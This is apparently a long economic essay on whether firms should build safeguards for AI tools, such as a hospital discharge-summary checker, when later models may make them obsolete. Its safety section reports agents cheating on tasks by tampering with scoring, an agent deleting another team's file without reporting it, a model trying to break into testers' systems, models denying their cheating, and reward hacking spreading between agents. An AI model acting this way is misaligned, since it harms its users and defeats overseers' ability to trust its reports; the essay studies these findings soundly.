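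Recent forecasts of AI progress have mostly been too low. The Forecasting Research Institute, in *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, reviewed 38 questions from a large forecasting tournament and found that models did much better on three benchmarks than participants had predicted. Superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting world events, were especially likely to guess too low. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reports a similar pattern on FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics. In August 2025 Todd predicted a score of 32% by the end of 2026, higher than most forecasts on the same panel. Models reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026.

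A specialist firm may, however, get its expectations from the companies that sell the models, and Todd found that the leaders of these companies were the main group that expected progress too soon. They were only slightly too optimistic. Todd suggests that a reader who took "six months" to mean six to 18 months would have done well. At 18 months, progress takes three times as long as promised, which is the size of the error in the example above.

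Benchmark forecasts also don't predict when a model will replace a safeguard in a particular hospital. Todd notes that AI's test scores beat most forecasters' predictions, but that they were right to expect no large effects on GDP or employment yet. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field, said people should stop training radiologists because AI would soon read scans better than doctors. O'Donnell and Jones (2026), who both work for organisations that train imaging staff, point out in *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists* that radiologists are still in demand a decade later. Demand for radiologists depends on much besides how well AI reads scans, so a hospital that planned its staffing around the technical forecast would have badly misjudged its need for them.

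### Replacements that are late, costly or partial

The example assumes that the next release does the checker's whole job from the day it comes out, at no cost. At a = 1.2 the firm is only $0.46m short of breaking even, so a small change in these assumptions could change its decision.

If the hospital needs three months to validate a new model before relying on it, the old checker protects patients for three more months, which is just about enough to make it worth building. Having to pay for the replacement also strengthens the case for building, because a firm that already has a checker can keep it and avoid that cost. If connecting and testing the replacement costs more than $0.5m, the firm does better to build now.

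When a release does only part of the checker's job, whether the checker is worth building depends on which part. According to the formula, the firm will build at a = 1.2 if k is above 0.25. The formula assumes that every release removes the same fraction of the remaining value, so the checker's value falls quickly. Suppose instead that the first release catches three-quarters of the errors and no later model catches the rest, because they come from how one hospital keeps its records. If the need to catch those errors lasted five years from today, the checker would be worth about $3.1m to the firm, compared with $2m if each release removed three-quarters of what remained. The firm should therefore ask both how many errors the next model will catch and which errors a better general model could never catch.

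A checker is less worthwhile if it takes time to build, because the release may arrive before it has protected anyone. If the firm pays $2m upfront and needs six months to finish, its limit falls from 0.9 to about 0.6 and society's from 1.9 to about 1.0. At a = 1.2, a checker that would be well worth having if it were ready today is therefore not worth starting, even after counting everyone's harm. However, the case for holding back the tool is stronger than before.

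### Harm that cannot be undone

The formula adds up harm year by year, so it leaves out the possibility that launching today will commit people to harm later. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) examines this problem for natural land. A developer who leaves a wild valley alone this year can still build on it next year, but can't restore it after building. If people will know more about the valley's worth by next year, even someone who doesn't mind risk has a reason to wait.

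The same reasoning applies to a drafting tool that a hospital couldn't withdraw for years, perhaps because it had dismantled its old way of writing summaries. Suppose, in a separate example, that the tool brings society $1m in its first year. After that, it is equally likely to prove safe, and worth another $6m, or harmful, and worth −$4m. Ignoring discounting, launching now is worth 1 + ½ × 6 − ½ × 4 = $2m. Waiting a year and launching only if the tool is safe is worth ½ × 6 = $3m.

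An analyst who forgot that the year would bring new information would value waiting at only $1m, the average of the two outcomes, and would launch. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, shows that this always understates the value of waiting, or at best gets it right, because

E[max(launch, don't launch)] ≥ max(E[launch], E[don't launch])

The left side is the average result for someone who chooses after learning the truth, and the right side is the average result for someone who must choose beforehand. The difference, $2m here, is the *quasi-option value*. Fisher treats it as equivalent to the option to postpone an investment, but Traeger (2014), in *On option values in environmental and resource economics*, distinguishes the two. The quasi-option value measures what learning is worth to someone who has held back, while the value of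 the option to postpone is the net gain from holding back. That net gain is $1m here, because holding back also gives up some benefits.

The OECD names three conditions for a quasi-option value: uncertainty, irreversibility and a chance to learn. If the hospital could switch the tool off after a year, launching now would be worth $4m and waiting would be pointless, even if some of the harm in that year were permanent. A patient's lasting injury counts in the first year at its full lifetime cost, but it gives no further reason to wait unless the launch also makes later losses unavoidable. A false allergy that staff copy from one record to the next would do that, since it can keep harming patients after the hospital drops the tool.

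Pindyck (1998), in *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy*, observes that a policy to prevent damage has sunk costs, which is a reason to wait before adopting it, but the damage may be permanent, which is a reason to act early. A firm that launches its tool without the checker keeps its $2m and can still build the checker later, but patients and the hospital lose the chance to avoid harm that they can't reverse. If the firm delays the tool along with the checker, it can still build later, and patients and the hospital can still avoid that harm.

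For AI in general, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, find that society should adopt a risky new technology gradually if some sectors may be unable to abandon it after a disaster. Firms that bear only part of the damage adopt it too fast. Faster improvement in the technology can make slower adoption better, because in the model the potential damage grows with the technology's abilities, and a short delay gives up relatively little when large benefits lie ahead.

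That argument relies on time alone revealing the danger. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that people learn at the same speed however many sectors use the technology. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, assumes instead that harm comes to light only through use. In the drafting-tool illustration, nobody would then learn anything by waiting, and waiting would be worth $1m, so launching would be better, even if it could not be reversed.

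Gans's case for speed is strongest when adoption is reversible. Let b be the yearly benefit, d the yearly damage if the technology is harmful, µ the probability that it is, and δ the weight on the second year. Adopting fully, then withdrawing if harm appears, is worth b − µd + δ(1 − µ)b. If b is 1, d is 4 and δ is 0.9, society should adopt as long as µ is below about 39%. Without the chance to learn, the limit would be 25%. (The January 2024 draft gives a higher limit because it has a minus sign where this expression needs a plus.) When adoption is irreversible, Gans finds that partial adoption can be best at first.

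The discharge tool probably needs both kinds of learning. Testing it on old cases would reveal missing drugs and invented doses before any patient was at risk, but the company may learn how often tired doctors approve a bad draft only by using the tool on a ward. In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) model learning through time and through use together, for a firm that may ignore harm to others. Going slowly keeps open the option to stop if bad news arrives. In another version of their model, waiting also gives people time to make the technology safer, and making it safer gets harder as use spreads. A company that expects the next model to fix its tool is relying on this kind of improvement, so it has a reason to start with one ward instead of 50 hospitals.

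## How soon do better models make a safeguard obsolete?

In the hospital example, the decision to build the checker depended on how often a new model is released that can do the checker's job. Nobody appears to have measured that rate directly, but economists have measured how fast models lose their customers, and other researchers have compared specialised systems with later general models.

### How fast a model loses its customers

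Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, studied sales on OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers buy access to models from almost every major provider. They used archived copies of its web pages to rebuild weekly records for 358 model versions from February 2024 to October 2026. Each version is a fixed set of trained weights that answers questions exactly as it did on its release date, so any fall in its market share is due to obsolescence rather than wear.

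For each version, they calculated its share of all paid revenue on the marketplace, starting in its fourth week to allow for the launch. They defined a frontier version as one that ranked in the top tenth for capability at release. The median frontier version lost half its share in 12 weeks and three-quarters in 20, and after a year it had about 4% left. Newer versions from rival companies took roughly four-fifths of the lost share. The provider's own newer versions took between a tenth and a third, and price cuts on older models accounted for almost none of the loss.

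The study also offers a formula for the speed of the decline. If rivals keep up with the frontier, a version loses share at a yearly rate of

θ × (1 − s) × g

where θ is how strongly buyers respond to capability, s is the version's own market share and g is the yearly growth in frontier capability. Zhang and colleagues estimate θ at 2.74, which means that a model one standard deviation more capable than another sells about 15 times as much. With g at 1.03 standard deviations a year and s at 1.6%, the rate is 2.78 log points, a fall of about 94% a year. A separate calculation of who gained the lost share, which uses neither θ nor g, gives 2.56.

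These are shares of a fast-growing market. OpenRouter's paid revenue rose about twelvefold during a typical frontier version's first year, so the median version still on sale at the end of that year earned only 8% less than at the start. If the market had grown only as fast as the largest developers' total revenue, its revenue would have fallen by 67% to 78%.

The decline also varies greatly by use. The table shows how long a frontier version takes to lose half its share of the text processed for each purpose. The last column measures this time from each version's peak, using approximate values calculated from the study's published ratios.

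| Use | Share of classified text | Half-life from week four | Half-life from peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | 50.7% | 9 weeks | 7 weeks |
| Finance | 2.5% | 19 weeks | 15 weeks |
| Law | 0.9% | 22 weeks | 15 weeks |
| Health | 0.8% | 38 weeks | 26 weeks |
| Translation | 0.9% | no decline | 62 weeks |

Measured from week four, translation shows no decline, partly because customers keep adopting a new version for most of its first year, which hides the later fall. This also happens in health, to a lesser degree. Measuring from the peak may exaggerate the decline, since a peak is partly due to chance. By either measure, models lose customers several times more slowly in health than in programming, and the headline figure of 12 weeks mostly describes programmers.

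Even 38 weeks may be too short for a hospital. OpenRouter's customers can change models by editing one line of code, and large organisations with negotiated contracts mostly buy elsewhere. Zhang and colleagues expect companies that have validated a model inside their own systems to move more slowly.

### The product can outlast the model

A specialist firm can keep its product and replace the model inside it. Zhang and colleagues tracked 277 applications and found that a frontier version's share within them halved in roughly 12 weeks, about as fast as on the whole marketplace. A new frontier version typically joined an application's ten most-used models within a week of reaching the marketplace. The applications that had relied on older versions grew slightly faster than the rest.

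A firm can keep using its old model, with the safeguards fitted to it, only until the provider stops serving that model. Across 141 versions from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral, providers stopped serving a version a median of 16 months after release (18 months for OpenAI and 10 for Google). They gave formal notice about 11 months after release, leaving firms around five months to move. A firm that waited would also miss most of the fall in prices, because providers rarely cut the price of an existing version.

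This limits the life of any safeguard that works with only one model version, even if the next model is no safer. Suppose the discharge-summary company adopts a model two months after release and writes corrections for that model's mistakes. If the provider withdraws the model 16 months after release, the corrections can last 14 months at most. In the earlier example, a safeguard had to last about 13 months to repay the firm, so corrections with the same costs and benefits would barely repay it. If the provider withdrew the model at 10 months, the corrections would lose the firm money but still benefit society.

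Providers similarly split their spending between the version they sell and the data, methods and infrastructure they carry into later versions. Zhang and colleagues estimate that after a successful release, a provider's lead in capability shrinks by 0.5 to 0.7 log points a year, or about 40% to 50%, while a single version's revenue share shrinks by 96% a year. They can't say how providers divide their budgets between the two kinds of spending, because no provider discloses it.

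The number of releases is weak evidence of how often one will replace a safeguard. A version in the top tenth for capability reached the marketplace about 11 times a year, and the pace may be rising. Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026), from a company that tests AI models, counts four Google DeepMind models in seven weeks. If one in 12 of the top-tenth releases did the hospital checker's whole job, the arrival rate would be about 0.9 a year, the point at which the firm stops building. If one in six did, the rate would be about 1.8, just below the point at which the checker stops being worth its cost to society. A manager who assumes that every such release will replace the checker uses a rate about 12 times the firm's limit.

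### What happened to specialised systems

Finance provided an early example of the risk in training a specialised model. In March 2023, two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4, the data company Bloomberg announced BloombergGPT, a model with 50 billion parameters that it had trained from scratch on text that was about half financial documents. *Are ChatGPT and GPT-4 General-Purpose Solvers for Financial Text Analytics?* (Li, Chan and colleagues, 2023) reported that GPT-4 correctly answered about 76% of a set of questions about company reports, compared with the 43% that Bloomberg had published for its own model. However, a much simpler model trained to pick out the names of people and organisations in loan agreements still did better than GPT-4 at that task.

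Med-PaLM 2, a general model that Google had adapted to medicine, scored 86.5% on MedQA, a set of questions in the style of the American medical licensing exam. In *Can Generalist Foundation Models Outcompete Special-Purpose Tuning?*, Nori, Lee and colleagues (2023) at Microsoft reached 90.2% with GPT-4 and no specialized medical training. Their method, Medprompt, found similar questions that the model had already solved and showed it those solutions. It then asked the new question several times with the answer options shuffled and took the most common answer.

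About five months later, Google's next medical model, Med-Gemini, narrowly beat Medprompt with 91.1%. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1-preview, a general model that works through a problem at length before answering. It scored about 96% with a plain prompt. *From Medprompt to o1* (Nori et al., 2024) reported that including solved examples in the prompt tended to lower o1-preview's scores, so a company that kept its old prompts could have gotten worse results from the new model.

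BloombergGPT and Medprompt, which were not safeguards, made up for a general model's weakness at reasoning or specialist knowledge, and the next general model had less of that weakness. Safeguards that compensate for the same kind of weakness will probably become obsolete in a similar way, but many safeguards serve other purposes.

Comparisons from 2025 and 2026 are less one-sided. *Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks* (Vishwanath et al., 2025) compared GPT-5 and two other general models with OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI, which help doctors look up medical evidence. The general models did better on both exam questions and conversations graded against doctors' criteria. But Wu and colleagues, whose NOHARM benchmark used real requests from physicians, found the lowest error rates in four clinical tools that look up sources. The two studies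 tested different products and models, so they don't strictly contradict each other. NOHARM is the better guide to a safeguard's value because it measured how much harm the advice could do, while exam questions supply all the facts a doctor would otherwise have to find.

In law, the specialists' advantage seems to have narrowed to the quality of their sources. In tests run in 2024, Magesh, Surani and colleagues found that research tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters gave false or unsupported answers to between 17% and 33% of queries, compared with 43% for GPT-4 (*Hallucination-Free?*, 2025). In a *Vals Legal AI Report* on legal research, published by the testing company Vals AI in October 2025, ChatGPT was about as accurate as three specialist products, at around 80%. The specialists still led by about six points for citing valid and relevant authorities. The two studies used different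 questions and grading methods, so the apparent trend is only suggestive. It does fit the pattern in medicine, where looking things up in a trusted source remained an advantage after specialised reasoning no longer was.

For the discharge tool, the trusted source is the hospital's prescribing record. A better general model may read that record more accurately, but only if someone has connected the model to it.

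### Which parts survive a change of model

A safeguard usually combines several parts that lose value at different rates. The previous section's formula gives the return each part must earn. With a discount rate of 10% and 1.2 suitable releases a year, a part that loses all its value at each release is worth building only if its yearly benefit is at least 130% of its cost. If the part keeps 80% of its value at each release, the required benefit falls to 34% of its cost. A firm that makes a single decision about the whole safeguard may therefore reject parts that would have paid for themselves.

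Prompts written to correct a model's habits are probably the least durable part of a safeguard, as Medprompt's history suggests. But those prompts may also contain the hospital's own rules, which can still apply when the model improves. For example, an instruction to list blood thinners first remains valid if the family doctors want that order, though it may need rewording.

A filter that runs outside the model can last longer. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes an early variant of OpenAI's model that, with its separate biological filters switched off, rarely refused requests that earlier models had refused. OpenAI corrected this after the testers reported it, and the variants with full safeguards refused throughout. A company that had no filter of its own and relied on the earlier models' refusals could have lost that protection when it upgraded. But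 a filter written to catch one model's stock phrase about allergies works only as long as models keep using that phrase.

**Fine-tuning.** Fine-tuning adjusts a model's weights by training it further on chosen examples. A firm can't move the adjusted weights to a successor model, but it can keep the examples. If doctors spent weeks correcting 2,000 summaries for the discharge company, those corrections probably account for most of the cost, and the company can use them to train the next model or to test whether that model needs fine-tuning.

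**Test sets.** The company needs its test cases whichever model it uses, but they can become less useful over time. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis dropped a test of graduate-level science from its main index because leading models had saturated it, scoring so close to the maximum that the test no longer separated them (Artificial Analysis, 2026). The next month it removed saturated and publicly available questions from its test of factual knowledge, and reported that 60% of the index now rested on private questions or answers (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Tests can also be compromised by what the American standards agency NIST calls *solution contamination*, in which an AI agent solves a test by finding information that it would not have in real use.

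The discharge company's cases come from confidential records, so leakage should be a smaller problem. Even a saturated test would be useful to the company, because newer models sometimes get worse. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) found that GPT-6.2 Sol scored two points higher overall than its predecessor but 14 points lower on a set of questions about software, because it more often left out key facts. A company that upgraded its discharge tool because of the overall score could have introduced more omissions, which an old test set would have shown.

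**Incident data.** A record of past errors contains information about both the model and the hospital. Suppose staff report 40 wrong doses in a year, 25 because the model misread a table and 15 because one ward enters late prescription changes in a separate system. A better model may make the first 25 reports irrelevant, but the other 15 will matter for every model until the ward changes its practice. Someone has to investigate each incident to tell the two kinds apart, so a company that stores complaints without finding their causes has a much less durable record.

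**Workflow controls** decide who must approve an action and what the software can do. They remain useful as models improve because they don't rely on the model's judgement. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a test in which an AI agent had to free up space in a shared store of software files. The agent deleted a large file that another team was using and finished without reporting it. A rule that stopped the agent from deleting other teams' files would have prevented the loss with any model.

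A better model can nonetheless make a control less effective. People check an accurate system less carefully, so if the drafting tool's error rate falls from one summary in 20 to one in 500, the company might do better to send doctors only the riskiest drafts rather than all of them. New abilities can also require new controls, for example when a model that only wrote summaries becomes able to change prescriptions.

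In many industries, a developer has to present regulators with a safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. Test results for one model are weak evidence about its successor, so the developer must run those tests again. But it can reuse most of the list of hazards and the argument for how each control addresses them. McDermid and colleagues note that developers in many sectors start the safety case early and revise it throughout the system's life.

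McDermid and colleagues give a reason to doubt that the provider's evidence will eventually replace the company's own. In the car industry, a standard allows engineers to analyse a component without knowing which vehicle it will go into. One of the researchers advised on an electric motor that a carmaker might fit to each front wheel, to the rear axle, or in several other arrangements. The engineers had to consider every possible arrangement, which was harder than analysing one real car. A model provider would likewise have to consider every hospital, bank and law firm that might use its model.

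The parts of a safeguard that a new model makes obsolete soonest are sometimes the ones protecting patients today. A test set can show that the current model omits blood thinners from its summaries, but this doesn't make patients safer until something corrects the summary or stops it from being sent.

### Does a more capable model behave more safely?

A firm that waits for the next model is usually counting on greater capability, since that is what providers advertise and most benchmarks measure. Waiting is justified if safety improves along with capability.

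In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) gave each of dozens of models a single capability score based on standard benchmarks, then checked how closely results on safety benchmarks followed it. Some followed it closely, including tests of moral knowledge and of whether a model repeats common misconceptions. Others, such as some measures of bias, did not. On a test of knowledge useful for making weapons, more capable models were more dangerous. The title refers to the risk that developers present ordinary capability gains as safety progress. The models in that study are now several generations old, but a buyer can still sensibly ask of each hazard whether the failure has become rarer as models improved.

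The best models of late 2026 give no clear sign that safeguards against made-up answers have become obsolete. Artificial Analysis asks models factual questions on many topics and measures how often a model that lacks the answer guesses instead of saying so. The rate was 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra, which ranked second on the firm's overall index in November, and 55% for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), published three weeks earlier, reported rates of 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. Argon scored about ten points lower than GPT-6.2 Astra on the overall index but guessed far less often when it lacked the answer.

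The rate covers only the questions a model fails to answer correctly, so a model that knows more has fewer chances to guess. Suppose one model knows the answers to 60 out of 100 questions and guesses on 59% of the rest, giving about 24 wrong answers. A second model knows only 50 but guesses on 4% of the rest, giving two wrong answers. The second is probably the better choice for a tool that has to report whether a patient has an allergy, provided someone can look up what it leaves blank.

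This test doesn't establish how either model would perform in a hospital, because it requires recalling facts from memory, while the discharge tool reads them from a record. But the gap between 4% and 59% shows how much models of similar standing can differ in a behavior that matters for safety. The two measures also partly overlap, since the overall index gives a 5% weight to not guessing, and Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) credits part of that model's rise to fewer made-up answers.

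Cheating rates vary even more. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI security, launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. The tracker measures how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks across 25 scenarios, including by tampering with the scoring or crossing a boundary that the task sets. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. Gemini 4 Neon, which Gray Swan reported on six days after Hydrogen, cheated in 8.0%. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest rate of the 20 models, at 62.8%.

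Those results offer some support for waiting, since Gemini 3.8 Flash is older and less capable than Google's Gemini 4 series. But capability alone doesn't explain the ranking. Grok 4.7 scored higher than Gemini 4 Carbon on a test of long office projects but cheated in 50.9% of Gray Swan's runs, according to the Ukrainian news site InternetUA (2026). Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 both cheated in 4.1%, although Fable is the stronger model. OpenAI and Anthropic built the seven models that cheated least, which suggests that how a company trains its models matters a lot.

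Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) reached a similar view from different tests. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* covers exercises in which models hack into a simulated computer system under set rules. Every model sometimes tried to break the rules, and more capable models did not clearly do so more or less often. In one exercise that the testers had accidentally made impossible, a model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's own testing systems. AISI attributes the differences between models largely to training methods.

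It also found that models often failed to admit to cheating when asked, and described it as wrong less than half the time. The reasoning that models wrote while working was not a reliable guide either. A specialist firm therefore can't rely on asking the new model whether it followed the rules. It needs a record of what the model did, and a person or another system to check that record. Hacking exercises are very different from discharge summaries, but a summary tool whose drafts must pass an automatic check before they go out could also satisfy the check without doing the work.

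A good score for a single model may not hold once several agents work together. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with six leading models and more than 20,000 agents. Agents that rarely cheated alone cheated 94% of the time after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. On a new problem where they could see no earlier work, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record.

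Even after an AI reviewer had rejected a teammate's cheat, 34% of the agents that saw the cheat still cheated. If the discharge company lets its drafting agents read one another's earlier work, its checker should remove rejected drafts from the shared record as well as flag them, so that other agents can't copy them.

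## Do firms invest less when they expect something better?

AI models lose customers quickly, but it is unclear whether managers consider this when they plan their spending. Testing this requires data on both what people expected and what they did next. Few data sets record both, so most of the evidence comes from industries far from AI.

### Circuit boards and machine tools

Weiss tested Rosenberg's argument on makers of printed circuit boards who were deciding whether to adopt surface-mount technology, then a new process. He used a multinomial logit, a statistical model that estimates how a firm's characteristics affect its choice among several options. According to Hoppe's survey, uncertainty about technological progress made firms less likely to adopt the version already on sale. The survey does not give the size of the effect.

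The obvious weakness is that firms unsure about progress may differ from other firms in ways that also delay adoption. For example, they might know less about the technology. But Weiss also found that firms with more skill and knowledge were less likely to adopt early, the opposite of what we would expect if ignorance caused the delay. This fits a theory by Jensen, in which a firm that is good at gathering information sets a higher bar for adoption because it gains more from finding out first. A less serious problem is that Weiss's result, as Hoppe reports it, concerns firms that are unsure about progress, not firms that expect it to be fast.

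The nearest evidence on computer hardware in Hoppe's survey is a 1993 study by Karshenas and Stoneman of computer-controlled machine tools in Britain. They used a duration model, which estimates how likely a firm is to buy in the next period if it hasn't already. Expectations, including expected prices, and characteristics such as firm size significantly affected when firms bought. They found little sign that a firm's decision depended on how many rivals had already adopted. These results may not carry over to safeguards, because a machine tool earns money for its buyer, while much of a safeguard's benefit goes to other people.

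### Workers who expect their trade to disappear

Learning a trade is also a sunk cost, and a new technology can make the trade worthless. *Obsolescence Rents* (Cavounidis, Chai and colleagues, 2024) models young workers who choose an occupation that they can't easily leave. Demand for the occupation has the same chance of collapsing each year, just as the hospital checker faces a constant chance of a release that replaces it.

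In the model, fewer young people enter the threatened occupation, so employers have to pay more to attract them. Cavounidis and colleagues call this extra pay an obsolescence rent. It may attract older workers because they expect to retire before the collapse. So while the threat lasts, employment falls, pay rises and the workforce gets older. An ordinary drop in demand would reduce both employment and pay, so researchers can distinguish it from a threatened collapse by checking whether pay rises or falls.

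Cavounidis and colleagues looked for this pattern among American teamsters, who drove horse-drawn wagons. They date the threat from motor trucks to about 1910, when only about 10,000 were registered, and the collapse of the trade to about 1919. They linked men's records across censuses and compared the rate at which men entered the trade in each decade with the rate for men of the same age in 1900–1910. Men who were 20 in 1910 became teamsters over the next ten years at about 66% of the earlier rate, while the oldest men became more likely to enter the trade. The pattern by age was much weaker among general labourers.

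Wages moved as the model predicts. In five cities, teamsters' union pay rose 8.1% relative to pay in similar trades between 1913–16 and 1919, then fell 19.8% in a year. But the rise was only marginally significant and did not begin until 1917, when the war may have increased demand for haulage. Cavounidis and colleagues reply that rail freight was roughly flat, though this is only indirect evidence about demand for wagons in cities.

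The employment figures have a similar problem. The number of teamsters fell by 17% between 1910 and 1920, but there were over a million trucks by 1920, so some of that fall was probably due to competition from trucks already in use. Such competition doesn't explain the greater entry by older men as easily, and that finding is the most convincing part of the study.

They also studied 301 modern occupations from 2005 to 2019, using Frey and Osborne's 2013 estimates of how likely computers were to replace each one. Employment grew about 3.5 percentage points a year more slowly in an occupation rated certain to be replaced than in one rated at no risk, and earnings grew 0.37 points faster. Among occupations that had been growing until 2013, the gaps were 2.3 and about 0.2 points. This evidence is limited because the risk scores are two researchers' estimates, and nobody asked the workers what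 they expected.

Higher pay kept some people entering these occupations. A specialist firm could similarly charge more for a safeguard that will soon be replaced, but only if its customers would pay. A hospital has little reason to pay more for a medication checker if it can't verify that the checker works, and patients have no say in the price. Expected replacement could therefore deter investment in safeguards more than it deterred people from becoming teamsters.

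### Bond prices after ChatGPT

*Equity Prices the Opportunity, Debt Prices the Risk* (Gandhi, Lu and colleagues, 2026) comes close to this question for AI but does not answer it. The researchers studied 10,245 bonds from 800 American companies between 2021 and 2024 and calculated each bond's credit spread, the extra interest investors require over government debt of the same length. They then compared companies whose staff did more work that generative AI could affect with companies whose staff did less, before and after OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022.

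Relative to a company one standard deviation less exposed, a company's spread widened by 0.062 to 0.079 percentage points, but its shares returned about 0.55 percentage points more a month. Gandhi and colleagues explain both results by arguing that ChatGPT gave exposed companies a real option, the chance to reorganise their workforce around AI at an unknown cost and with unknown odds of success. Shareholders gain most if the reorganisation succeeds, but lenders share the losses if it fails.

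The paper's model includes the standard rule that a firm should wait until adoption is worth more than some threshold, but the paper doesn't test whether firms follow it. It has no data on capital spending or on when each company adopted AI, so it infers the option from market prices. The amount of uncertainty in the model was chosen to reproduce a spread difference of 0.08 percentage points, so the model's match to that figure is not independent evidence. There is better evidence that uncertainty rose, because option prices implied larger swings in exposed companies' shares and analysts disagreed more about those companies' earnings. Uncertainty can make waiting worthwhile, but these measures don't show whether any firm waited.

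The closest this research comes to measuring investment is a companion paper's finding that exposed companies substantially reduced their net borrowing after ChatGPT's release. Some may have postponed projects, while others may have borrowed less because their borrowing costs had risen. Spreads widened by 0.13 percentage points among companies with below-median credit ratings, with no detectable widening in the better-rated half. The lower-rated companies therefore faced the prospect of AI and more expensive finance at the same time, and either could explain their lower borrowing.

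The option in the model is also about whether to adopt AI at all. A specialist firm that has already adopted AI faces a different choice when it decides whether to build a checker before the next AI model comes out.

### What executives say they are doing

Many firms are already buying AI, which suggests that firms are not generally waiting for it to improve. For *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*, Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 750 American executives, mostly chief financial officers, around the end of 2025. In that survey, 58.5% of firms had invested in AI that year and 85.4% expected to in 2026. Part of the increase may come from the wording, since the 2025 figure is based on a yes-or-no answer and the 2026 figure counts any planned spending above zero.

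Most of these investments are small. The median firm with fewer than 500 employees planned to spend $12,500 in 2026, and the median larger firm $300,000. In a follow-up answered by 183 executives, smaller firms put 64% of their AI spending into subscriptions, services and training, and 24% into building or customising their own systems. For larger firms, the shares were 55% and 31%. In a revision of May 2026, Baslandze and colleagues describe adoption as broad but shallow. *Firm Data on AI*, a survey of nearly 6,000 executives in four countries, similarly finds that 69% of firms use AI, but that the executives themselves use it for an average of an hour and a half a week.

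The theory of waiting gives a firm little reason to put off renting a model, because it can cancel the subscription. But a firm that rents today's best model could still postpone the expensive, irreversible work of testing it and connecting it to the firm's records. High adoption is therefore compatible with a lot of waiting on safeguards, or with none, since a small business may subscribe simply because it employs no developers.

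Firms in the survey that hadn't invested also gave their reasons, and could give more than one. Of these firms, 42% said the technology was too immature, 36% said their staff weren't trained to use it, 36% had privacy concerns, 33% were uncertain what it could do, and 18% found it too expensive. A manager who called the technology immature might have been waiting for it to improve, or might have had no opinion about next year's models. The listed reasons didn't include expecting a better version soon.

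Spending delays that follow disappointing results are also ambiguous. Idaho Business Review's *Business leaders agree AI is the future* (2025) reported that the research firm Forrester predicted companies would delay about a quarter of their planned 2026 AI spending by a year. Returns had been weak, with only 15% of the 1,576 executives in Forrester's survey saying AI had improved their profit margins over the past year. An executive who delays after a poor result may expect the next model to be much better, or may have stopped believing that AI will ever be profitable, and the budget would look the same in either case.

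### Telling waiting apart from other causes

Suppose the discharge-summary company hasn't built its checker. A cheap loan should lead it to build if the problem is money, and an order from a large hospital group should if the problem is demand. If the problem is a shortage of skilled staff, the most skilled firms should build first, though Weiss found something like the opposite for circuit boards. Size can matter too. Hoppe cites a study by Rose and Joskow in which smaller electric utilities adopted new technology later, possibly because it is profitable only at a large scale. Only a firm that is waiting for the next model should change its plans on learning that the model will arrive late.

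News about AI can affect several of these causes at once. A hospital that hears about a better model may postpone buying the drafting tool, and the company that makes the tool may then spend less on safeguards because it has lost a sale. A researcher who compared spending before and after the news would mistake the effect of weak demand for a decision by the company to wait for better AI.

One way around this is to compare two safeguards within the same firm. Imagine that the company is considering some corrections to the current model's prompts, which the next suitable release will make useless, and a test set that keeps 80% of its value at each release. With a discount rate of 10%, the formula for a safeguard's value gives the yearly benefit that each needs, as a share of its cost:

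| Change in the firm's situation | Prompt corrections | Test set |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point: 0.4 suitable releases a year | 50% | 18% |
| Firm now expects 1.2 a year | 130% | 34% |
| Discount rate rises to 15%, still 0.4 a year | 55% | 23% |

More expensive finance adds five points to both the corrections and the test set. Expecting faster progress adds 80 points to the corrections but only 16 to the test set. If firms that expect fast progress cut short-lived safeguards much more than durable ones, finance and a general loss of customers are both unlikely explanations. Skill is harder to rule out, because prompts and test sets may need different people.

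Even a good study could miss the effect if it looks only at average spending. The discharge-summary company abandons the checker if its forecast rises from 0.4 to 1.2 suitable releases a year, because its limit is 0.9, but a further rise from 1.2 to 2 changes nothing. If most firms are already far from their limits, a change in expectations would have little effect on average spending, though it could decide whether the few firms near their limits invest.

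### What a test on safeguards would need

None of these studies measures spending on safeguards, testing or assurance. Baslandze and colleagues divide AI spending into hardware, internal development, operations and other spending. The weeks a clinician spends agreeing on test cases could fall under internal development or appear only as salary. The case that expected AI progress deters investment in safeguards is therefore an inference from studies of circuit boards, machine tools and careers, supported by theory.

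A direct test would need data on how much a firm spends on each safeguard, separate from spending on the product it protects, and on when the firm expects a general model to do the same job. Researchers would have to collect this forecast before the firm decides whether to fund the safeguard, because a manager who has already cancelled one has a reason to say that the next model will make it unnecessary. The CFO Survey, from which Baslandze and colleagues drew most of their sample, runs every quarter and could add both questions cheaply. Most of its respondents buy AI for ordinary business use, though, so researchers would also need a panel of specialist firms in fields like medicine and law.

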